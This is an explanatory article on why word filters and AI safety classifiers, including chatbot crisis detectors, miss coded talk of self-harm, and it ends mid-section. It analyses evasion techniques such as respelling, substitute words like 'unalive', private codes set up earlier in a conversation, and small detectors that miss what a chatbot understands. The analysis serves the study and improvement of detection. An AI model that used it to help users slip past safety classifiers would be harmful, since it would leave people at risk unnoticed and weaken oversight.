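# Why word filters and safety classifiers miss coded talk of self-harm

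## What self-harm filters look for and how people avoid the plain words

Social media companies and the makers of AI chatbots use automated filters to detect writing about suicide and self-harm, among other subjects. Some filters compare a text with a list of words, while others use a statistical model to score it. Both kinds have difficulty because people who talk about self-harm often avoid the plain words. They respell them, replace them with other words or symbols, or only hint at what they mean.

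*Coded language* is any wording that conveys self-harm to its intended reader without the plain words, whatever the writer's motive. *Algospeak* is coded language that people use because they expect an automated filter to suppress the plain words. The best-known example is "unalive", which users have settled on as a way to refer to death or suicide, according to an explainer in The Conversation. People disguised their meaning long before the internet. The same explainer mentions rhyming slang, in which "dog and bone" meant a telephone and was later shortened to "dog", so one gang member could ask another to phone him without nearby police understanding.

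### Where a filter sits

On a social platform, a filter may act on a post, a search or a recommendation, and the rules differ for each. Meta's *Suicide prevention* says that Facebook and Instagram remove posts that celebrate or promote suicide or self-harm, fictional depictions of either, and anything that shows methods. People may write about their own struggles, but Meta uses automated tools to try to keep those posts out of recommendations. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) says that an Instagram search for a term clearly associated with suicide or self-harm returns no results, only directions to helplines and other support. Instagram also hides posts about personal struggles from teenagers, even when the posts are allowed and the teenagers follow the author.

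A chatbot filter can act on the user's message, the model's reply, or the conversation as a whole. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, runs "a small AI model that scans the content of active conversations". When that model detects possible suicidal thoughts, a banner appears pointing to human help, such as the 988 Lifeline in the US and Samaritans in the UK. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, describes classifiers that block replies that go against the model's safety training. It reports that some of these replies got through, usually because the classifier had scored their severity too low.

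OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary by itself may mean something different after earlier signs of distress. OpenAI therefore has a model write short factual notes about such signs, called safety summaries, and uses them in later conversations for a limited time.

All these filters are separate from the chatbot, which both companies also train to recognise distress and respond to it. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner comes from a separate detection system, not from Claude. The chatbot may therefore respond carefully to a message the filter missed, or poorly to one that triggered the banner.

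### Harmful content and people at risk

Self-harm filters have two jobs, which are to remove content that could hurt readers and to recognise when the writer may be in danger. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) tested detectors on posts from a Reddit crisis forum. They warn that researchers call both jobs "suicide content detection", although the first assesses the text and the second assesses its author.

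Whether a post is harmful and whether its author is at risk are separate questions. A post that encourages strangers to hurt themselves is harmful, but it reveals very little about whether its author is at risk. A moderator would have no reason to delete "I wish I weren't here any more", but a friend would want to know about it.

Harmful content and people at risk also call for different responses. Platforms remove harmful content. For a person at risk, Meta's reviewers may send support resources or, in serious cases, contact emergency services. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a gentler approach, in which an adult user names someone in advance. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern, trained staff review the conversation, and if they agree, the named person gets a brief notice without any transcript. Recognising risk is now partly a legal duty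 too. Krishnan and colleagues note that a California law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods and to refer anyone who expresses such thoughts to a crisis service.

In practice, companies use much the same systems to keep self-harm content from readers and to identify users who may be at risk. Instagram blocks some searches to keep content from the reader. Since 2026, several such searches within a short time also trigger a message to parents who supervise the account. These alerts rest on an inference about the teenager, and Meta accepts that some will go out without real cause for concern. The filtering service that OpenAI's *Moderation* documents gives a text separate scores for promoting or depicting self-harm, for encouraging it or giving instructions, and for the speaker's expressed intent, which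 is the only score that concerns the author.

### Kinds of detector

A *keyword filter* is a rule that acts when a text contains an entry from a list of words or patterns. A pattern can be looser than a word and might, for instance, match a tag with any number of repeated letters at the end. But someone has to think of each entry first.

A *trained classifier* learns from texts that people have labelled. It learns which features go with which label, then gives each new text a risk score. The operator acts on scores above a chosen threshold. Some of the classifiers that Krishnan and colleagues trained use only word counts as features, with extra weight for words that are rare across the collection. Others use an encoder, a neural network that turns a whole text into a list of numbers reflecting how its words occur together.

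A *moderation API* is a trained classifier that a company offers as a service to flag content that violates its policy. OpenAI's returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category and a yes-or-no flag. OpenAI warns that customers who set their own thresholds may have to reset them from time to time because it keeps upgrading the underlying model.

A *prompted language model* is a general language model, like those behind chatbots, that is given written instructions and a text to classify. In the Krishnan study, a psychiatrist wrote instructions defining four levels of severity, and the model output a single letter. The model doesn't need to be trained for the task, and the task can be changed by rewriting the instructions.

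*Lexical detection* checks which words occur, *semantic detection* assesses what the text means, and *intent-based detection* assesses what the speaker may be about to do. Lexical detection will miss the death in "My villain gets unalived in chapter three" unless "unalived" is on its word list. Semantic detection should recognize the death, and intent-based detection should identify the speaker as a novelist who is in no particular danger.

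The type of filter doesn't determine whether it detects words, meaning or intent. A trained classifier that counts words is still doing lexical detection. Instagram tries to infer intent for its alert to parents using only search terms and a count of searches, while OpenAI uses a trained classifier to score intent. A prompted language model can do any of the three, depending on whether its instructions are to assess the words, the topic or the person's intent. Anthropic's classifier flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as possible ideation, so a story might well trigger the banner.

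### Five kinds of coded language

In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) sorted coded expressions on many subjects into eleven mechanisms by how a writer hides a meaning and how a reader recovers it, deliberately leaving out motive. Five broader kinds are enough for self-harm.

Some users respell a banned word or tag, for example by adding extra letters to the end. The result is a *lexical variant*, a respelled form that keeps the original meaning. Others replace the plain word with a substitute, and "unalive" is the standard example. A symbol or emoji can also replace words. Members of a forum might post an umbrella to mean that they are having a bad night. A private code needs only two people. Two friends might agree that "the kettle's on" means "please ring me", which an outsider would read as an ordinary phrase. People can also be indirect without using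 a code. In "I don't think I'll be around for the summer", every word has its usual meaning, and the reader has to infer the point.

A better list can catch some of these expressions, since a pattern can undo a respelling and a glossary can add "unalive" once enough people use it. But no glossary will include the kettle, and the remark about the summer contains no term to list. Real expressions also mix these kinds, so Firoozfar and colleagues allow one expression to fall under several mechanisms. Their two trained annotators agreed closely on which of 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts contained something coded, so people can often spot it in context, though neither annotator could have recognised a code private to two strangers.

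*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a study of 7,744 Chinese online reviews, 900 of them with coded language, uses a narrower definition that counts only intentional encoding. It excludes dialect and jargon because, although they may confuse outsiders, nobody has disguised them. By that standard, plain indirectness would not count, and perhaps neither would "unalive" from a teenager who picked it up from friends and wasn't thinking about filters. The narrower definition is sensible for restaurant reviews, but the wider one is more useful for self-harm because a filter can miss the teenager's message whether or not they meant to evade it.

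### Degrees of risk

"Self-harm" can mean either *non-suicidal self-injury* (NSSI) or suicidal behaviour, which clinicians treat as distinct. In *Suicide and self-harm content on Instagram*, Picardo, McKenzie and colleagues (2020) quote the usual definition of NSSI as direct and deliberate destruction of body tissue without intent to die. Suicidal behaviour involves at least some intent to die, but a post often does not reveal the person's intent. Six of the studies in their review described Instagram content without contacting the people who posted it. Picardo and colleagues point out that these studies therefore could not confirm whether the meaning was suicidal.

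Suicidal thoughts also come in degrees. *Passive ideation* is a wish to be dead or not to exist. *Active ideation* is thinking about ending one's life, with or without a plan. Clinicians have tended to treat the passive form as a milder precursor to the active one. Kentopp, Francisco and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Next‐Day Passive Suicidal Ideation in At‐Risk Youth*, argue that passive ideation deserves the same urgency. They cite a meta-analysis that linked it to later suicide attempts and estimated its lifetime prevalence at nearly 11% in general population samples.

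The usual ladder for these degrees is the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale. Researchers at three American universities developed it for a 2007 study of adolescents with depression, and in 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration made it the standard for clinical trials, according to the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*. The screening version, in the Research Foundation for Mental Hygiene's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2008), has five rungs of ideation:

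1. a wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up
2. general thoughts of ending one's life
3. thoughts that include a method, without a specific plan or intent to act
4. some intent to act, without a specific plan
5. intent to act, with a plan at least partly worked out

A sixth question is whether the person has ever done, started or prepared anything to end their life. Someone who answers no to the second question skips to the sixth.

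The scale is an interview in which the interviewer asks blunt questions in plain language. A filter can't ask questions and has only what the person chose to write, which may be a single line. The lowest level of the scale is also the easiest to express without using a word on the filter's list, as in "fall asleep and not wake up."

Krishnan and colleagues adapted the scale to single posts, with four levels. *Indicator* covers mentions of suicide with no sign of personal risk. *Ideation* covers passive ideation and serious distress. *Behavior* covers active ideation with signs such as urgency or thoughts of a method, and *Attempt* covers a past or imminent attempt. Each level corresponds to a response, from making sure resources are available up to emergency care.

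### How to score a detector

The table shows ten invented texts. A clinician and a detector each rated them 0 for no sign of risk, 1 for passive ideation or 2 for active ideation.

| | Text | Clinician | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A soup recipe | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A complaint about a late bus | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A film review | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | A question about homework | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | A notice for a suicide-prevention charity walk | 0 | 2 |
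| 6 | "Some days I wish I were dead" | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | "I want to fall asleep and not wake up" | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | "Everyone would manage better without me" | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | "I have been thinking about ending my life" | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | "I keep thinking about unaliving myself" | 2 | 0 |

We first score only whether a text shows risk, counting any rating above 0 as an alarm. *Recall* is the share of true cases that the detector catches. It catches three of five (texts 6, 7 and 9), or 0.60. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are true, which is three of four, or 0.75, because the charity walk text set off a false alarm. *Specificity* is the share of harmless texts that the detector doesn't flag, which is four of five, or 0.80. *F1*, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.67.

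Grades of severity need other measures. *Macro F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores for each level. The three levels here score 0.73, 0.50 and 0.40, so macro F1 is 0.54. Every level counts equally, however few texts it has, so missing a rare level lowers a detector's score as much as missing a common one.

Macro F1 doesn't measure how far off a wrong rating is, but *quadratic weighted kappa* does, by squaring the gap between the two ratings of each text. A miss by two levels therefore counts four times as much as a miss by one. In the table the squared gaps average 1.0. The average expected by chance is 1.42, found by pairing every clinician rating with every detector rating, all hundred combinations. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the two averages, or 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If the detector had rated text 10 as passive ideation, which is still wrong,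 macro F1 would have slipped to 0.53 but kappa would have risen to 0.49. For comparison, three psychiatrists who rated the same 20 posts for Krishnan and colleagues reached kappas of about 0.94 to 0.96 with one another.

Precision depends heavily on how rare the true cases are. When the same detector, with the same recall and specificity, screens 10,000 texts of which ten show risk, it catches six and raises 1,998 false alarms, so its precision falls from 0.75 to 0.003.

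Lowering a filter's threshold catches more people at risk but also raises more false alarms. *Development and validation of the SuPr-10 questionnaire for suicidality assessment* reports this trade-off for a questionnaire that sorts patients by whether they have ever attempted suicide. At the lowest cut-off, it caught 83% of those who had, and 34% of the patients it flagged had made an attempt. At a much stricter cut-off, it caught 39%, and 50% of those it flagged had made an attempt. The right threshold depends on what an alarm leads to. Anthropic would rather offer support needlessly than miss someone, which is reasonable for a banner that the user can dismiss. That preference is harder to justify when an alarm leads to an unwanted emergency evaluation, which Krishnan and colleagues warn can take away the one place where people felt safe enough to talk.

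## Why detectors lose accuracy when speakers change their words

"I keep thinking about ending my life" and "I keep thinking about unaliving myself" mean the same thing, but a detector may flag one and miss the other. Where the error occurs depends on how the detector classifies a sentence.

### A keyword filter, step by step

A keyword filter usually normalises the text, looks for a match and then acts. Normalising removes differences that shouldn't matter, such as capital letters and punctuation, and may also reduce words to their roots. *Understanding Mental Health Content on Social Media* (2025), a review of detection methods, gives the example of "running" becoming "run", and lists "end my life" among the phrases that suggest suicidal thoughts. Reducing words to their roots turns "ending my life" into "end my life". If that phrase is on the list, the filter takes the action its operator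 chose, such as hiding the post or showing a helpline.

The sentence with "unaliving" goes through the same normalising step, but the filter then misses it because the word isn't on its list. A keyword filter doesn't take account of surrounding words such as "I keep thinking about" or "myself", so it treats the sentence the same way as text unrelated to self-harm. Adding "unalive" to the list wouldn't help it detect the next substitute.

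### Why fuzzy matching is only a partial repair

A word filter can be improved by also flagging words that are close to an entry on its list. The usual measure is *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one string into another. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation*, used it to measure how far respelled Instagram tags had moved from the banned originals. They gave insertions, deletions and substitutions equal weight. Using different weights made little difference in preliminary tests.

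Suppose a platform has banned an invented tag, #greyday. Someone who lengthens it to #greydayyyyy has inserted four letters, so the edit distance is four. #greydaysoup, a tag about lunch, is also four edits from #greyday. A filter that flags everything within four edits therefore catches both tags, and lowering the limit to three misses both. No cut-off can catch the first without the second, because edit distance measures differences in spelling, not meaning.

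Matching words by edit distance is even less reliable when the words are short. "Dear", "head" and "read" are each one edit from "dead", while "unalive" is six edits away. The nearest common word to "unalive" is probably "alive", which is two edits away and means the opposite.

A pattern that allows for repeated final letters would catch #greydayyyyy without flagging the soup, but it would miss other kinds of changes. Stewart and colleagues used patterns to collect candidate tags, then checked them by hand instead of relying on distance to decide what they meant. This left 672 real variants. Fuzzy matching can find suspicious spellings for a person to review, but it can't find a substitute that shares no spelling with the original.

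### The same sentence in a trained classifier

A trained classifier can use more information than a word filter because it can weigh every word. It splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns the tokens into a *vector*, a list of numbers. It then computes a score from the vector and compares the score with a threshold.

The simplest kind of classifier gives each known word or phrase a weight. The weights below are invented. The classifier starts from a baseline of −4, because most texts are harmless, and adds the weight of each word or phrase it recognises. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−total)), turns the total into a score between 0 and 1.

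| | "…ending my life" | "…unaliving myself" | "…treating myself" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| "I keep thinking about" | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| "end my life" | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| "myself" | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | 2 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Score | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags only the plain sentence. "Unaliving" never appeared in its training data, so the word adds nothing to the score. The coded sentence therefore gets the same score as a remark about treating oneself, and no threshold could separate them.

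An encoder has a better chance of recognizing coded language. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) describes two functions, one that turns the text into a vector and another that turns the vector into a verdict. The first usually comes from a language model already trained on a great deal of general text. Such a model has a fixed vocabulary of word pieces (about 30,000 in BERT, a widely used encoder) and breaks an unfamiliar word into several of them. If "unalive" was common in the general training text, a sentence containing it may get a vector close to that of the plain version. If not, the encoder can use only the fragments and the surrounding words.

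An ordinary word with a private meaning is harder still. The encoder has seen "the kettle's on" many times, and always about tea.

A few words can be enough for a classifier to give a text a high score. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, tested an early version of OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scored each of eight categories with a separate component. They took texts with high scores and removed tokens one at a time for as long as the score stayed above 0.8. On average, texts of 722 characters shrank to 16. The classifier might still have given these texts high scores without those fragments, because other parts might also have been enough. About 97% of the fragments looked unsafe, so the classifier was mostly responding to the right words, but the test also showed that it was weak on typos and deliberate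 disguises.

OpenAI was already trying to reduce this dependence on particular words. When it used a language model to write artificial training examples about self-harm, it instructed the model in one template to leave out the phrase "self-harm". The findings are from 2022, and the company has since upgraded the classifier.

### Distribution shift

Both failures are cases of *distribution shift*, a difference between the language a detector was trained on and the language it is used on. The words can change, as when "unalive" replaces a plain term. The share of texts that show risk can change, perhaps because a chatbot becomes popular with teenagers. The meaning of the same words can also change, as when a group of friends starts using a remark about the kettle as a call for help.

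Markov and colleagues measured this effect by training a classifier on about 90,000 public examples and testing it on real traffic from OpenAI's services. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect detector. The score for self-harm was 0.063, the lowest of the eight categories. It rose to 0.621 after they added artificial examples and 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic to the training data.

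Public examples of self-harm were also hard to find, so that gap could come from training on the wrong kind of text or on too few examples of self-harm. A further experiment helps separate these causes. The researchers kept the public examples, added 100,000 *unlabelled* texts from real traffic, and trained the model to represent both sources in a similar way. The self-harm figure rose from 0.063 to 0.281. They added no new labels, so at least part of the original failure came from the mismatch between public text and real traffic.

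Detectors can also lose accuracy when the platform changes. In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) trained four encoders to sort posts into normal, depression, anxiety and stress. They measured AUC, the chance that an encoder ranks a random true case above a random other text. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The encoders scored at least 0.98 on held-out posts from the training collection, but between 0.64 and 0.70 on Reddit comments and about 0.60 on tweets. For 14 of the 16 combinations of encoder and category, none of the ten words that most influenced the classification of the original posts were among the ten most influential for tweets.

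These figures probably overstate the effect of vocabulary alone. The original posts averaged 118 words, compared with 14 in the Reddit test set and 19 in the Twitter one. The labels also differed. The new test sets recorded emotions, and Pall and Yadav counted sadness as depression and anger as stress, so part of the drop may come from testing the models on a different task. They argue that the labels aren't to blame because the drop persisted when they merged categories in several ways, but every version still used emotion labels. None of the categories was self-harm.

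Some kinds of shift are much easier to repair than others. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that may decline to answer when they are unsure, using requests to a software assistant. When out-of-scope requests became more common, precision fell to 0.75. Reweighting the data could restore it to 0.94, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. Reweighting did not help when the correct label for the same text changed, because the texts themselves looked the same. Only fresh labels helped. When the change affected 5% of cases, fresh labels restored precision, but the system lost about half its answers. At 10%, the recalibrated system declined everything. A filter would have the same problem with the kettle sentence, which would appear as often as before, while only the friends would know that its meaning had changed.

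### Why nobody notices

A detector doesn't produce an error message when it starts missing more people. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that accuracy can fall from 95% to 80% unnoticed until someone labels recent texts, which may take days or weeks. Monitoring the overall stream of text for changes may not help much. *DriftGuard* (2026), which deals with toxic comments, warns that coded harmful language can increase while the stream as a whole changes only modestly. Self-harm is a tiny share of most traffic, so even a complete change in how people talk about it could go unnoticed in the overall stream.

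Retraining tends to work once someone has found the new wording. Pall and Yadav gave their encoders a few hundred labelled examples from the new platform, and AUC rose by 0.22 on average, though they ran this experiment only once. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a commercial safety filter that its operators retrain for each new threat. On one kind of political misinformation, the filter's score rose from 22 to 99 out of 100. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) first try a repair that takes fewer resources, and retrain the classifier only if that fails. They add a small model that uses the classifier's internal signals to estimate which verdicts are wrong and correct them. In the best case, this model caught 81% of the unsafe content that the classifier had missed.

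Finding the new wording is the harder part, because choosing texts by the current model's scores works worst for messages that the model confidently gets wrong. Markov and colleagues chose some texts for human labelling at random, some because the current model gave them a high score, and some because their score was close to 0.5. Self-harm made up 1.85% of the texts chosen this way, compared with 0.09% of a purely random sample. But only the random part of the selection could pick up a coded message that scored 0.08. At 0.09%, a random sample of 2,000 texts would contain about two that the labellers marked as self-harm, and perhaps neither would be coded.

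### A game between speaker and detector

Ordinary slang changes for reasons unrelated to filters, but people adopt algospeak in response to them, so updating a filter can prompt another change in wording. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi and colleagues (2004) argued that methods designed for ordinary drift don't solve this problem because they don't account for changes that depend on the classifier.

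One model of this problem treats spam filtering as a game between two players. Classifier labels emails, and Adversary sends spam, which it can alter first. Each alteration has a cost, and Adversary gains something if the spam gets through. Adversary finds the lowest-cost set of changes that would get the spam labelled as legitimate, and makes them only if they cost less than the gain. For example, a spammer won't edit an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells anything.

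In their experiment, Adversary gained 20 units for getting a message through and lost one for each word changed. A simple classifier added up evidence word by word, much like the invented example above. It missed 94 of 481 spam emails when nobody had altered them. It missed all 481 when Adversary could add innocent words, and 408 when Adversary could only replace words with synonyms.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a classifier that took Adversary's strategy into account. With added words, it missed 93 emails and fully recovered its losses, but with synonyms it still missed 164. Coded language resembles the synonym case more closely, since people swap words and don't usually pad their messages. In a repeated version with added words, the classifier and Adversary kept adjusting to each other. The classifier came to treat the words Adversary used as suspicious, so Adversary dropped them. Once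 they no longer looked suspicious, Adversary used them again.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which the detector moves first. A player called Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features. Another player, Contestant, sees the rule and may change those features, but doing so reduces Contestant's payoff. Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so someone facing rejection gains 2 by becoming accepted, and will change their features only if the change subtracts less than 2. Jury scores a point when its decision is right for the person's *original* features.

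For a post, acceptance would mean that it stays up, and the drawbacks of a coded word would be the effort of learning it and the readers it loses. If those drawbacks total 0.3 on this scale for "unalive", everyone who expects a removal will switch to it. If they total 2.5 for a more obscure code, those people will keep using plain words and let the post be removed.

A sensible designer bases a classifier on features that are hard to change. Hardt and colleagues tested this on 7,076 short user tips from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. A spammer can easily write a longer message, but removing the link defeats the purpose of sending it. A classifier that accounted for how hard each feature is to change did better than a standard one, even when people gamed it only a little and the assumptions about difficulty were partly wrong.

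This gives a theoretical argument for semantic detection. People can easily swap words, especially once everyone knows the substitute, but someone who wants others to know about a wish to die can't remove that wish from the message. However, Hardt and colleagues proved that finding even a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable under some assumptions about how hard it is for people to change what the rule measures, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to rules that are only locally optimal. These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out a good detector in practice. Keeping the rule secret isn't a dependable solution either. Hardt and colleagues note that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions.

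### Does a distressed person calculate?

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that even spammers know everything about a classifier, including the weight of each word. Someone writing about self-harm knows far less. They may have heard that certain words get posts removed, or seen it happen to a friend.

A distressed person may also want to keep a post from being deleted but still hope that somebody notices it, whereas an adversary always wants the classifier to fail. Hardt and colleagues object to earlier models in which one side's gain is the other's loss, because a good student and a good college both benefit from an admission. Their objection applies even more strongly to self-harm detection, because both sides gain from a correct alarm if it leads to help that the person wants.

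So the model describes some speakers much better than others. It fits an account that promotes self-harm and keeps getting banned, or a chatbot user who fears that a plain statement will bring the police to the door. It poorly describes someone who just talks the way their friends do.

A group can change its words as the Hardt model predicts without anyone calculating. If a platform removes posts with plain words, the posts that remain contain other words, and newcomers copy what they see. The effect on the detector is the same as if they had switched deliberately, but the motive matters more when choosing a remedy. In the Hardt model, people switch only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and the company controls part of the benefit. People have little reason to hide from a banner with a phone number, but much more reason to hide from an alert to their parents. A company that makes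 its detector more sensitive and its response more drastic at the same time may therefore lose some of the recall it hoped to gain.

### Wording that escapes the filter can also lose readers

Spammers who disguise their messages weaken their sales pitch, while people who want others to understand them risk being misunderstood. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) describe this second problem as a trade-off in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. The more a speaker alters a message, the less likely a detector is to flag it, but the fewer readers will understand it. They describe a message's success as the share of readers who understand it multiplied by the chance that it escapes detection.

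As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a message's score is the share of readers who understand it multiplied by its chance of escaping detection. A plain message that everyone understands but that the detector catches 90% of the time scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.10. A lightly coded version that 80% understand and the detector catches 40% of the time scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A heavily coded version that only 20% understand and the detector catches 5% of the time scores 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. The best choice for a broad audience is therefore between plain language and heavy coding.

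Shared background changes the result. If 95% of a close group understand the heavily coded version, it scores 0.90, and they have no reason to use anything milder. Fillies and colleagues take this idea from the linguist Herbert Clark, who described conversation as a joint activity that depends on what the participants know in common. The need to be understood therefore limits how obscure a code can become for a wide audience, but hardly does so for a small one. This is a problem for self-harm detection because the messages that matter most may be between two friends with a private code.

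Fillies and colleagues tested the idea on COVID-19 misinformation, not self-harm. They wrote 20 sentences and altered each with seven techniques at five strengths, which made 700 versions. Seven language models then judged whether each sentence contained misinformation and tried to recover the original words. As the alterations increased, detection fell steadily in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and technique, and recovery of the words fell steadily in 33.

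The technique used to disguise words affected detection more than the choice of model did. Respellings did little to prevent detection, probably because they follow familiar conventions. Substitute words prevented it more often, but they also quickly destroyed the meaning. GPT-4o-mini could recover the original after a single substitution only about 40% of the time, yet it still flagged most sentences after two, presumably because the rest of the sentence revealed the subject. For that model, comprehension failed before detection did, so there was no range in which substitutions evaded detection but remained understandable.

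This result should not be applied directly to people. All the readers were language models, so the experiment didn't measure whether a human would have understood. The test was also stricter than checking whether readers understood the general meaning, because it required them to recover the exact word. The researchers altered words in order of their influence on a model's verdict, which an ordinary speaker wouldn't know. They also wrote the alterations themselves, so none had become familiar through months of use in a community, as "unalive" did after what would have been a baffling start.

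### When the only reader is a chatbot

On a social platform, users write for other people and a machine detector checks their posts, whereas a chatbot user writes to one machine while another checks the conversation. Fillies and colleagues used models as readers, which is a weakness if the question is about people but makes their test more relevant to chatbots.

Users who want a useful answer can disguise a message only so far, because the chatbot still has to understand it. If the detector understood everything the chatbot does, no wording could be clear to the chatbot but missed by the detector. In practice the detector may well be less capable, because it has to check every conversation using little computing power. Anthropic describes its own as a small model. A small classifier will miss any coded expression that only the larger chatbot can interpret.

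Shared background can also develop within a single conversation, without a community or any practice. A user might write early on, "when I say it's raining, I mean I don't want to be here", and an hour later, "it's raining again". A chatbot with the whole conversation available can connect the two messages, but a classifier that scores one message at a time would treat the second as a comment about the weather.

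A chatbot user has no followers to reach and no post to protect from deletion, so much of the original reason for algospeak is gone. Some people will still use their usual coded terms. Others may speak more plainly to a chatbot than they would in public, and some may not care whether it understands them. This reasoning doesn't establish how many people are in each group, which determines how much coded language a chatbot's detector encounters. Error rates in live chatbots would have to be measured separately.

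### What a few missed cases do to the numbers

Suppose a company screens 10,000 conversations, of which 100 show risk. Its detector has 90% recall and 99% specificity. It catches 90 of the 100 and raises 99 false alarms among the other 9,900, so its precision is 90 out of 189, or 48%.

Now 40 of the 100 people adopt coded wording, which the detector catches 30% of the time. It still catches 54 of the 60 who use plain words, but only 12 of the 40 who don't. The last column is based on the assumption that the company responds by lowering the threshold, so that the detector catches 95% of the plain cases and 60% of the coded ones, but specificity falls to 96%.

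| | Everyone uses plain words | 40 people use coded wording | Same, with a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at risk caught | 90 | 66 | 81 |
| People at risk missed | 10 | 34 | 19 |
| False alarms | 99 | 99 | 396 |
| Precision | 48% | 40% | 17% |

The number of people missed more than triples to 34, and 28 of them had changed their wording. The company's reviewers see only the alarms, which drop from 189 to 165, while precision falls by eight percentage points. They could easily conclude that fewer people talked about self-harm that week.

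Lowering the threshold catches 15 more people and adds 297 false alarms, or about 20 for each extra person. The exact ratio depends on how the detector ranks coded messages against harmless ones. If it gives coded messages intermediate scores, lowering the threshold modestly will catch many of them. If it scores them like the remark about treating oneself, the company can catch them only by flagging the harmless remarks as well.

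The choice of threshold can matter a great deal even when a detector ranks cases well. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested three moderation systems on AI-generated images, including images of self-harm. OpenAI's system ranked the self-harm images very well, with an AUC of 0.95, but at a threshold of 0.5 it caught only 15% of them, and 93% of its alarms were right. The other two systems caught 59% and 65%, but only about 9% to 18% of their alarms were right. Images are a different problem from text, but the trade-off is the same. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that OpenAI doesn't reveal the threshold behind its moderation API's yes-or-no flag, so customers who rely on the flag don't know where the threshold is set.

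The 1% rate of risk assumed in the example is also high. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled in 2022. At that rate, the original detector would raise about 28 false alarms for every true one, even if everyone used plain words.

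## What users did after platforms banned self-harm and eating-disorder tags

In February 2012 the Huffington Post published an exposé of Tumblr blogs that glorified extreme thinness. By May, Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr had all announced measures against content that promotes eating disorders. *Beyond the hashtag* (Gerrard, 2018) reports that all three platforms began to show a public service announcement to people who searched for certain tags, and that Instagram stopped returning results for some of them. Users could still put a banned tag under a photo, but nobody could find the photo by searching for that tag.

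Tags were an obvious first target for platforms because users had already labelled their own posts. Judging an unlabelled image is much harder. When the photo site Flickr introduced automatic labels in 2015, it tagged pictures of the Dachau concentration camp with "jungle gym" and "sport". A tag ban avoids that problem by checking only words. It is the simplest kind of keyword filter, and the bans let researchers observe how users respond to one.

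Much of this research concerns eating disorders, not self-harm, but the policies that Gerrard quotes from Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr all class promoting eating disorders as a form of self-harm. The communities also overlap. University of Georgia's *Adolescents use social media to post about self-injury* reports that people who used self-injury tags often added tags about suicide, depression or eating disorders. This overlap makes the eating-disorder studies relevant, but their numbers may not apply to self-harm.

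### Respelled tags on Instagram

Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, collected 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014, a period that starts before the bans and ends well after them. They looked for lexical variants of 17 eating-disorder tags that Instagram had banned from search or covered with a warning. Using pattern matching and hand checks, they identified 672 variants, about 40 per tag.

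The variant spellings grew more complex over time, as measured by their edit distance from the original tags. Communities that used the variants also showed 15% to 30% more participation in and support for pro-eating-disorder content, and the other tags on their posts were more often toxic or about self-harm.

Megan Moreno, a physician in Seattle, told the radio station KNKX that after Instagram blocked the plain tag for self-harm, users added an extra "m" to the end. Instagram eventually blocked that version too, so users added another "m".

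In *Understanding the Language of Self-Harm on Instagram*, Moreno, Ton and colleagues (2016) started from the lengthened tag. They studied 201 public posts from the second half of June 2014, according to a later review, *Social Media Use and Mental Health*, although Picardo's review puts the number at 225. From these posts they identified ten tags whose meaning an outsider might not guess, some of them respellings and others innocent-looking words or phrases. One, a name for the community, returned about 900,000 results. Instagram showed a warning for only a third of the relevant tags.

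A sample of about 200 posts from less than two weeks can't establish how common any of these tags were among people who self-harm. It is better evidence of what the tags meant because, as Picardo and colleagues point out, Moreno's team was the only one in their review to check meanings against further evidence, beyond having two people agree on a label. The 900,000 results are harder to interpret because some people will use a harmless-sounding tag without referring to self-harm.

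### Did the bans cause the respellings?

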